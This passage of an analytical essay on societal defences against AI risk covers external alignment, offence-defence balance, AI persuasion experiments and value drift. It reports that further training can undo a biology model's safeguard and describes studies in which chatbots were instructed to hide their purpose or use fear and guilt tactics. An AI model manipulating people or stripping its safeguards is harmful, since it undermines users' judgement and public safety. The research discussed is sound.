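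Nielsen admits that this is only a rule of thumb. It fits nuclear weapons less well, because a chain reaction is something new and not just a stronger version of a familiar process. Still, the quantum mechanics that helped physicists build the bomb also led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had those without the danger. The argument doesn't show that destroying is as easy as protecting. The relative difficulty of the two varies from one field to another, and Nielsen regards it as a question about how our universe happens to work.

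One response to dangerous knowledge is to build safeguards into the tools that provide it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, tried this with Evo 2, an AI model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. The developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 does extremely badly when asked for a virus that infects humans. But the developers also released the model and its training code, so anyone could train it further on the missing viruses, and gene therapy companies have a commercial reason to do so. The developers warned that further training might defeat the safeguard. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt did something similar to a language model, and made it far more helpful to someone who wanted a pandemic virus for only a few hundred dollars.

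A company can make this harder by keeping its model private, but it can't stop others from building a similar model without the safeguards. Armed forces, some companies and some open-source groups will want systems that answer every question. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that unrestricted systems are also inherently easier to build. Their developers have the fixed goal of understanding the world as well as possible. Developers who add safeguards must first agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and people keep changing their minds about this. Secrecy and regulation might delay unrestricted systems, though he doubts the delay would be long. GPT-3, a language model that seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, had many better open-source competitors four years later, some of which cost relatively little to train.

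Nielsen concludes that protection must also exist in the surrounding world. He thinks the danger of AI, like that of fire, depends on its surroundings. Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself, so that it does what its developers or users intend. He contrasts this with external alignment, which means making the world outside the system safe. External alignment can include diplomacy, and he cites examples such as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat helped found in the 1950s and which helped bring about later treaties.

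Nielsen shows that the good behaviour of one AI system can't protect a society from all the others, and this is enough to support his conclusion. He goes too far when he calls powerful and stably aligned AI an oxymoron, because one company's system might stay aligned for decades.

### What fire protection costs

Nielsen models external alignment on how people deal with fire. Anyone can start a fire at no cost, and it may kill many people. Safety matches, which light only on a prepared strip, prevent accidents but do not stop arsonists. Societies mostly rely on fire engines, building laws and similar measures, which keep most fires small no matter who starts them.

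*Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) estimates that fire cost the country $328.5 billion in 2014, or 1.9 per cent of GDP. Protection accounted for $273.1 billion and losses for $55.4 billion, so Americans spent about five dollars on protection for every dollar they lost to fire. In *Which Future?* Nielsen writes that the country spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, which is true only if the losses count as spending. His 2025 essay gives the correct split.

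*Total cost of structural fires in U.S. reached $328.5 billion in 2014* (Building Design+Construction, 2017) lists what the money for fire protection bought, including fire prevention systems in new buildings, fire departments and insurance. Insurance compensates people after a fire, so less than the full amount went to prevention. But the total covers only fires in buildings and leaves out wildfires and vehicle fires.

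These figures give a rough sense of when defence might become unaffordable. Fire protection took about 1.6 per cent of GDP. If protection against some new weapon cost ten times as much, it would take 16 per cent, which a frightened country might be willing to pay. At a hundred times as much, it would cost more than the country's entire GDP.

Nielsen mentions two ideas for countering biological threats, both of which he calls speculative. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio, imagines wearable devices that would detect a nearby threat and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. The other idea is to secure buildings. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, and that both cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot. Nielsen's point is that a rich society could do a great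 deal if biological disasters became common, not that everyone should live in a laboratory. At that price, 500 square feet for each of some 340 million Americans would cost $170 trillion, several times what the country produces in a year, so most buildings would need something much cheaper.

### When markets supply safety

Companies provide a good deal of safety without being forced to, because people don't buy toasters that electrocute them. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety. It works best when the customer suffers the harm quickly and can easily see what caused it.

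Flying meets both conditions. A crash is sudden and public, and the victims are mostly the airline's own customers. By Nielsen's figures, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, or about 7.5 per cent a year. He even treats the Boeing 737 MAX scandal as evidence that the system works, because it cost the company so much money. When he asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand, the man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate but which would be very slightly safer.

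Nielsen takes this answer as a sign that market demand for safety is already strong. It also shows that the market supplies only limited safety, since airlines provide only as much as their passengers will tolerate. Governments also regulate airlines closely, so market demand is not the only reason flying has become safer.

These conditions don't hold for asbestos or air pollution. Illness from asbestos usually appears decades after people breathe it in, so customers had little chance to punish the companies that sold it. Air pollution is easier to notice, but much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the car or the electricity. In cases like these, governments or other institutions have to provide the protection.

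Refrigeration shows markets both succeeding and failing at safety. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. These were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer, a harm that was spread thinly across everyone and took decades to understand. Governments eventually agreed to phase the chemicals out under the Montreal Protocol. Commercial interest helped, because Du Pont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell them. It supported the change after some hesitation, and Nielsen wonders whether the treaty would have succeeded if Du Pont had fought it.

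AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent some harms and weak ones to prevent others. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Failures like this gave later developers a reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Customers like models trained this way, so companies will pay for much technical alignment anyway. They have far less reason to pay to protect strangers from a pathogen that someone designs with a rival's model.

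Nielsen concludes that technical alignment makes AI easier to sell, and that the money then speeds up the development of more powerful systems while protection in the outside world falls behind. He compares this to a swimmer with weak arms who concentrates so much on strengthening them that his swimming gets worse. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

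This accusation rests mainly on the success of ChatGPT, which depended a good deal on human feedback and helped to start a race among AI companies. It is hard to know how much later the race would have begun otherwise. Nielsen also agrees that a society with superintelligence would need aligned systems, so somebody has to do alignment research. He claims, more modestly, that one more researcher would usually do more good working on safety that no company will pay for. That could be true even if alignment research has hardly affected the pace of AI.

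Governments can also change what the market rewards. Economists recommend taxing a product by the amount of harm it does to third parties, and Nielsen considers such a tax for AI. It is hard to decide how large the tax should be. The Obama administration valued the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10, and the Biden administration at more than $200. An AI tax would be even harder to set, because scientists understand the dangers hidden in an AI model far less well than they understand carbon dioxide. Nielsen still thinks it is worth starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

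### Getting the defence first

A society can also try to have a defence ready before it has the weapon. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The version Nielsen quotes also includes speeding up beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risk.

Suppose a weapon will exist in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and that each unprotected year carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Over the five-year gap, the chance of disaster is about 41 per cent. If researchers finish the defence three years earlier, the chance drops to 19 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years would have the same effect.

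Critics object that imperfect defences only delay disaster. If a new weapon of this kind appeared every ten years and always left a two-year gap, a society would have only about a 12 per cent chance of getting through a century without disaster. With five-year gaps, its chance would be about half of 1 per cent, so imperfect defences are still well worth having. The critics are right that repeated delays are not enough, since the gaps must also get shorter or less dangerous. But Nielsen's view already requires this, because he expects a society to keep improving its protection for as long as people keep inventing things.

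Slowing a technology usually requires someone with the power to forbid it, which worries Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He set out an alternative in his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with the enthusiasts that delaying technology does great harm, but he thinks that AI differs from other technologies and calls for unusual care. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, which he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He has said that the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him complaining that too many plans on both sides of the AI debate would give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

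The programme for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists fields including defence against disease, computer security, physical resilience and better ways for the public to work out what is true. Some protections in these fields, such as vaccines, give nobody power over the person they protect. But the fire code, as Nielsen says, is compulsory and many people dislike it. Without compulsion, one careless landlord could endanger a whole street. A society that accepted only decentralised defences might therefore have to give up some of its best ones.

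Nielsen calls a similar programme "coceleration", which means speeding up safety together with other capabilities. He puts more weight than Buterin's slogan does on the safety that markets fail to supply.

Researchers who study how societies can adapt to advanced AI try to apply the same approach to capabilities that will probably spread. One hope is that responsible organisations will have better AI than attackers and can use their lead to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, points out that this may fail. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structure might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The lead could also disappear if progress in some field reached a ceiling and everyone else caught up.

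Defensive tools can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which a company can use to repair its systems and a criminal can use to break into them. So it is not always obvious which technologies differential development should speed up.

### When more investment favours the defender

Whether such a tool makes people safer depends partly on how much both sides use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens to the offence-defence balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. The balance is, informally, how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. It may change as investment grows, although some scholars have treated it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, a fixed ratio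 of 3:1 would mean that $6 million is just enough to overcome defences worth $2 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success that an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. They pick some level of success, *S*\*, and divide the defender's investment by the smallest investment with which the attacker could reach it:

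*R*(*D*) = *D* ÷ min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}

A larger *R* means an easier attack. More investment favours the attacker if *R* rises as *D* grows, and the defender if *R* falls. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, more investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when spending is high enough.

A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, because an invader can go round it. With twice the money the country could close the gap, and its protection would much more than double. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been noticeably better off if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

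The same can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search equally hard, so each has a probability *p* of finding any particular flaw, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw she finds. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw she missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
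|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, more searching at first mainly helps the attacker, who needs only one. Once the defender is finding nearly all of the flaws, more searching leaves the attacker less and less to exploit. AI that makes flaws easy for everyone to find could therefore make software more dangerous for some years and much safer after that.

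This happens only if the defender keeps up, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that the result assumes companies will invest in defence. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 99 per cent while a neglectful company's stays at 10 per cent, the attacker is practically certain to get in. Companies often fail to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people, so the outcomes in the favourable half of the table may require regulation or public money.

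Not every kind of attack follows the pattern either. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow it, but that missile defence probably does not. One difficulty is that each new missile must be intercepted, whereas a flaw only has to be repaired once. A defence that stops 90 per cent of missiles lets through ten out of 100, or 100 out of 1,000. If both sides' forces grow tenfold, so does the damage, and a country could not survive many nuclear warheads.

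Some biological weapons may be like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase this advantage. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against whatever other technology people had. His extreme example, which he considers logically possible but implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to stop people from developing the science that led to it. A society that relies on defensive technology alone is not safe from threats of this kind, and has to consider Bostrom's stronger remedies or forms of monitoring that protect privacy.

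*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends pushing the balance between attack and defence further towards defence, whichever side it favours now. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find an exception in a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive forces to deter each other. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly, so a small shift towards defence from that point could leave both states worse off.

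This is a reason for caution about rivalry between armed states. It applies less to misuse by a small group, which doesn't bargain with its victims and whose attack with a pathogen could last a long time and do a lot of damage. Even a modest improvement in defence seems worth having against that danger.

### Could a superintelligence protect people better?

Some of Nielsen's critics would rely less on institutions. They think a well-aligned superintelligence could offer a more stable solution, because it could foresee dangerous inventions, refuse to develop them and respond much faster than a parliament. Human scientists have sometimes shown such foresight. Biologists recently abandoned work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, because they feared immune systems would not recognise them. A superintelligence might notice such dangers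 earlier and more often.

Nielsen replies that unless the organisation controlling the one aligned system achieved total dominance, others would soon build superintelligences too, some of them for conflicting purposes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that if a single system will dominate the world anyway, alignment is the goal. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that the market already pays for. But he finds the issue complicated, and thinks that alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely but also brought it closer.

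Byrnes seems to be right about his own scenario. Fire codes and better vaccines would not restrain a system that nobody could oppose, so safety would depend entirely on the system's goals. This also makes the plan very risky, because people would have no other protection if the designers had made a mistake. If several powerful systems existed instead, people would still need protection from the systems' owners, even if each system obeyed its owner perfectly.

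## Safety as resistance to manipulation

Those owners could change other people's minds. Voters and officials decide which dangers a society guards against with measures such as vaccines and fire codes, so anyone who controlled their judgement could turn all of that protection to other uses. Nobody was hurt in the imagined society whose government manufactured its citizens' contentment. If that society still counts as a disaster, a civilisation is safe only if its people can keep forming their own beliefs and values while others try to interfere.

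A society that is safe from manipulation needs some way to tell manipulation from honest argument. It can't stop people from influencing one another altogether, because that would end teaching and politics.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation changes what people believe or want by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Coercion uses force or threats to restrict what they can do, while rational persuasion offers them reasons they are free to reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as harmful even if it fails or the person ends up better off, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves.

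Philosophers have not found a definition of manipulation that fits every familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) imagines that Irving can't persuade Tonya with reasons, so he might exaggerate, nag her, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which covers the exaggeration but not the nagging, since Tonya would easily notice it. On another account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that he himself thinks is unwarranted. On this account, a salesman manipulates a customer if he frightens her about a danger he knows to be trivial, but not if he is sincerely frightened of it himself.

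In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a harder case. Ms Jackson is ninety and probably has no more than six months to live. She demands a scarce and expensive treatment for a condition that does not threaten her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, because a younger or healthier patient would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky.

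On the trickery account, the doctor manipulated Ms Jackson because he chose his wording for its effect and did not think it gave her any reason to refuse. This is so even though what he said was true, she thought about it, and he had to express the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the last of these points with the example of a crowded train. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. If the doctor had sincerely thought his wording was the clearest way to explain the risk, he could have used the same words, with the same effect, without manipulating her, so a transcript of their conversation would not show whether he had done so.

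Gorin argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good arguments. In his example, a man who stands to inherit from his cousin shows him the strongest arguments against the existence of God, knowing the cousin would not want to live without God. The cousin reasons carefully, loses his faith and kills himself. One could reply that the man is wicked but not manipulative. But if Gorin is right, checking facts will never catch every manipulator, and people also need to know what a speaker is trying to achieve.

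### Why attackers may have the advantage

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries about a world with many powerful AI systems, some of which obey nobody while others serve owners with conflicting aims. Each owner could gain by using AI to shift other people's values in his favour, even if they lost more than he gained. Technical alignment would not prevent this, since these systems would be doing what their owners wanted. (Well-meaning systems might also corrupt people's values by accident, which is a separate problem.)

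Dai argues that attack is easier than defence because an attacker can measure success. The attacker only has to check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in ways that benefit the attacker. Developers can train an AI to get better at anything they can measure. But a defender has to train an AI to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Ms Jackson's case shows how hard that is even for a person who knows all the facts.

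People with simple, fixed aims have a further advantage. Suppose the members of a sect care only about the glory of their god and are certain they have nothing more to learn about morality. They can tell their AI to block every message that might change their values, and by their own standards they lose nothing. They can still try to convert everybody else. Someone with complex values who is unsure what is right can't block messages as safely, because one of them might have shown her that she was wrong.

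She could use a filter, but it would make mistakes. Suppose she receives 100 manipulative messages, the filter stops 90, and each of the other 10 has a 5 per cent chance of changing her values. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A stricter filter would lower this chance, but it would also block more of the honest arguments she wants to hear.

Isolating a person completely from AI influence would mean cutting her off from her friends too, since they might be repeating what an AI had told them. It would also stop most moral learning. Many people who turned against slavery did so after somebody argued with them, and a person who hears no objections has to discover all her mistakes by herself.

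*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a 2024 memo, describes this conflict more precisely. To find good values, people need something like a duty to listen to new ones, but they also have to avoid "traps". The memo defines a trap as a value system that a person would be more than 50 per cent likely to adopt permanently after merely considering it, and that is at most 1 per cent as good as the one she would reach through perfect reflection. To be safe, she would have to recognise a trap without considering it. One suggested solution is for an AI to simulate her hearing an argument and check whether it convinces her through steps that seem sound to her or by exploiting a flaw in her brain. Another is to prove cryptographically that a value system has some desirable property without revealing anything else about it.

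Both the traps and these solutions are speculative. The memo's evidence that values can be "viral" is the spread of Christianity and Islam, but many people have heard of both religions without converting, and some converts have left. No known idea comes close to meeting the definition of a trap. Dai's argument doesn't require traps, since a society could lose its values through many small changes, but it doesn't show how large the attackers' advantage is.

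### The reply from explicit reasoning

One reply to Dai is that people can reason explicitly, so they can notice when something is misleading them. They also have instincts that can check their reasoning. A man whose theory implies that a massacre will bring about a golden age may still feel that killing so many people is wrong. When people's instincts conflict with their reasoning, they feel confused and may stop to think.

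Dai accepts that this often protects people from one another. But it fails if reasoning and instinct err in the same direction, or if a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He regards Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators have already got past both, and he doubts that the protection would hold against much more capable manipulators.

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after AI models tried to persuade them in a text conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Compared with people who had no conversation, participants moved by about 9 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The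 paper estimates that combining the most effective methods would move people by about 16 points, or 26 among those who disagreed at the start. In the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

Personalising the messages added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade them by exploiting personal information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. It also made some models less accurate, and the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because telling another model to make up information did not make it any more persuasive.

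The same experiments bear on Dai's claim that attackers can easily train models to succeed at manipulation. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and then had it choose the best of at least a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model. For commercial models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points. Dai is right that developers can train models directly for persuasion, but the effects of this method fell far short of control over people's minds.

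*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies. The human experts could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and were given paid research time. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

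| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and had seen what it would have said in their place. The AI did equally well or better in conversations with people who started out opposed. Of those opponents, 48 per cent ended up supporting the policy after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human groups.

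In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who replied, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Its results give little support to the idea that one conversation can permanently take control of someone's judgement.

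Some of the effects extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included signing real petitions.

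### Did people notice?

The participants did not reason well enough to spot falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. The participants had little at stake, and people may check claims more carefully before an important decision, but these results are still evidence against the simple form of the reply to Dai.

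Warning people what a chatbot has been instructed to do can make them more sceptical. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade about them. Over the conversation, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This group also reported arguing back more in their own minds.

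The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI. The effect of the fuller warning suggests that people can use explicit reasoning against a persuader once they know what it is trying to do. The warning is only a partial defence, because people who received it still moved 6 points towards a position they knew the chatbot had been instructed to promote.

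How much of this was manipulation is debatable. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, and most of the AI's claims were accurate, so in many ways it was persuading people with reasons. But it was also told to conceal its goal. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative tactics more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards with one-sided information about a policy, an investment or a health supplement. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt with some of these people, and not to deceive the rest.

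On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, and neither significantly affected donations. On health, the version not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief, while the manipulative version was more likely to reverse one. Neither significantly changed what people were willing to do about their health. The manipulative version used the listed tactics in about 30 per cent of its replies on public policy, against 9 per cent for the other, but using them more often did not consistently make it more successful. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so the findings of the large British experiments may not hold elsewhere.

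### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies measured a lasting change in someone's basic values. A person can change her mind about a tax or a railway while caring about the same things as before. Most participants also had only one short conversation on each issue. Someone who confides in an AI every day for years might change more, or she might become harder to persuade as she learns its habits.

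The experiments also exposed each participant to one persuader at a time, while voters in an election hear from several. Equally capable systems on opposite sides might cancel each other out, or they might leave voters too overwhelmed to judge. The closest test is probably *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which people talked to a chatbot before a discussion with other people. Those whose chatbot opposed their views changed their opinions more than the others. This is some evidence about the value of hearing the other side, but the study didn't test what happens when two persuaders compete for the same person.

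No one measured the effect on a whole society either. Suppose that a tenth of a country's adults each had one conversation as effective as those in the 2026 experiments. If the effect faded at the same rate and did not spread, average opinion ten months later would have moved by about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. That might matter in a close referendum, but it would barely change the society as a whole. Few people may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour outside a paid study. But people pass opinions on to one another, and politicians respond to opinion, so the total effect could be larger than the sum of the conversations' direct effects.

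The experiments therefore support a limited version of Dai's worry. AI can already out-argue skilled people in text, and its audience is bad at noticing false claims. It is still unknown whether anyone could use AI to change a society's values.

### Protecting shared judgement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation. Courts could enforce it against obvious frauds but would struggle with Ms Jackson's doctor, whose guilt depends on what he was thinking. A society can also protect the conditions in which people form their judgements, without deciding whether each message is manipulative.

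People need independent sources. Suppose three sources are each wrong about a question one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If all three get their information from the same AI model, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, as if there were one source. Manheim's backups that share a bug have the same problem. Having several chatbots doesn't help much if one company supplies the model behind them and decides which positions it will argue for.

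Traceable claims would help because listeners are bad at spotting false ones. In the 2025 experiments, an AI's accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so machines could check many claims cheaply if persuaders had to give their sources. But a persuader can still mislead people with carefully selected facts, so listeners should also be able to find out who is speaking and for what purpose. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but telling people this made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest requiring auditable disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions. This would put honest campaigners at a disadvantage, since participants who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign, and a foreign intelligence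 service would presumably ignore the rule.

Time to deliberate also seems to matter. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. They changed speed and length together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A society might limit how fast automated campaigners can reply, or leave several weeks between the end of a campaign and the vote. Most of a conversation's effect fades within months, so a delay should weaken it, unless the campaigners can start the conversation again.

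The most useful protection might be an adviser that is loyal to the person it advises, which many commercial advisers are not. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61 per cent of people who shopped with a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored product. When the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion did, so a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence of whose interests her adviser served.

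A loyal adviser would owe a duty to its user, as a lawyer does to a client, and nobody else could pay to change its advice. It could check claims as fast as a persuasive AI produced them, and point out what a message left out and who stood to gain from it. It would still face Dai's problem of telling a harmful message from a valuable challenge, but it could leave the decision to the user instead of blocking either. The user would need to be able to verify its loyalty, because anyone who secretly controlled the advisers of millions of people could manipulate them far more effectively than a stranger with ten minutes of their time.

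## Safety as control over how values change

Even a perfectly loyal adviser could change what its user cares about. The user might ask it questions for ten years, get honest answers, and end up wanting things that would have appalled her at the start. Nobody would have manipulated her, but neither she nor the adviser could easily tell whether she had become wiser or lost something important.

A whole society can be in the same position. If Europeans had been able to fix their values permanently in 1500, they might still be burning heretics. But a society whose values can change in any direction could abandon religious toleration, or anything else it now cares about. On this account of safety, people need enough control over how their values change to resist some changes and accept others.

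### Drift, revision and replacement

Value drift is a change in values that people would not endorse on careful reflection. In reasoned revision, people change their values because they have learned something or heard a good argument, and they would endorse the change on reflection. Replacement happens when people with different values outnumber or conquer those who held the old ones, so a society's values can change without anyone changing their mind.

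The spread of farming could have changed values through drift, revision or replacement. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and values probably shifted from equality towards accepting rank. The change was drift if each generation grew up with slightly more powerful chiefs and the first would have been dismayed to see where this was leading. It was revision if villagers accepted a chief because they found that a large settlement could not resolve its quarrels without one. It was replacement if villages with chiefs raised more children and drove the foragers off the best land, in which case the last foragers may have been as egalitarian as their ancestors.

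Nobody can interview these people, and the remains of their villages might look much the same in each case. But the remedies differ. Better education and more open debate might have prevented drift, but would have done little for foragers who were losing their land.

### How helpful AI could corrupt values

Dai describes two problems. The first is that AI systems could corrupt people's values while trying to help them, and the second is deliberate manipulation.

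Dai starts from known weaknesses of machine learning. Image-recognition software that is very accurate on ordinary photographs may mislabel a panda as a gibbon after somebody alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Software also tends to fail in situations unlike those in its training. Dai thinks human values probably have the same weaknesses, and that people judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations, whose limits nobody knows.

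Helpful AI could take people outside that region in several ways. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could offer them pleasures they can't resist, like a much stronger version of today's video games and social media. If they asked for help with moral questions, it could give them extremely persuasive but wrong arguments.

An AI that searches hard for what people like is especially likely to find flaws in their judgement. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would ruin people's lives but appeals enormously to them because of a quirk in how they think. A friend who suggests ten plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one like that. An AI that considers 100,000 plans will almost certainly find at least one, and if it recommends the plan people would find most appealing, it may well choose one that would ruin their lives.

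Dai argues that people can be wrong about what they value because their values apply to their mental picture of a situation, which can break down when the situation is strange enough. He suggests that many ineffective charities already exploit a flaw in how donors judge whether they are helping. He also thinks some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that somebody acquired because a cosmic ray hit her brain seems to have less authority than one she learned as a child and can defend. This is plausible, but many values fall between these two cases.

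An AI could try to avoid the problem by asking its user what she wants, but explaining a strange choice to her might itself change her values. A very cautious AI may have to settle for poor options that seem safe, while one that isn't cautious enough may corrupt her despite its efforts.

Dai discussed the size of this risk with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano agreed that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is hard. But he thought it was more urgent to make AI systems try to do what their users want, and guessed that work on society's values was about a tenth as cost-effective. Dai thought the two risks were comparable, and put each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived fairly soon.

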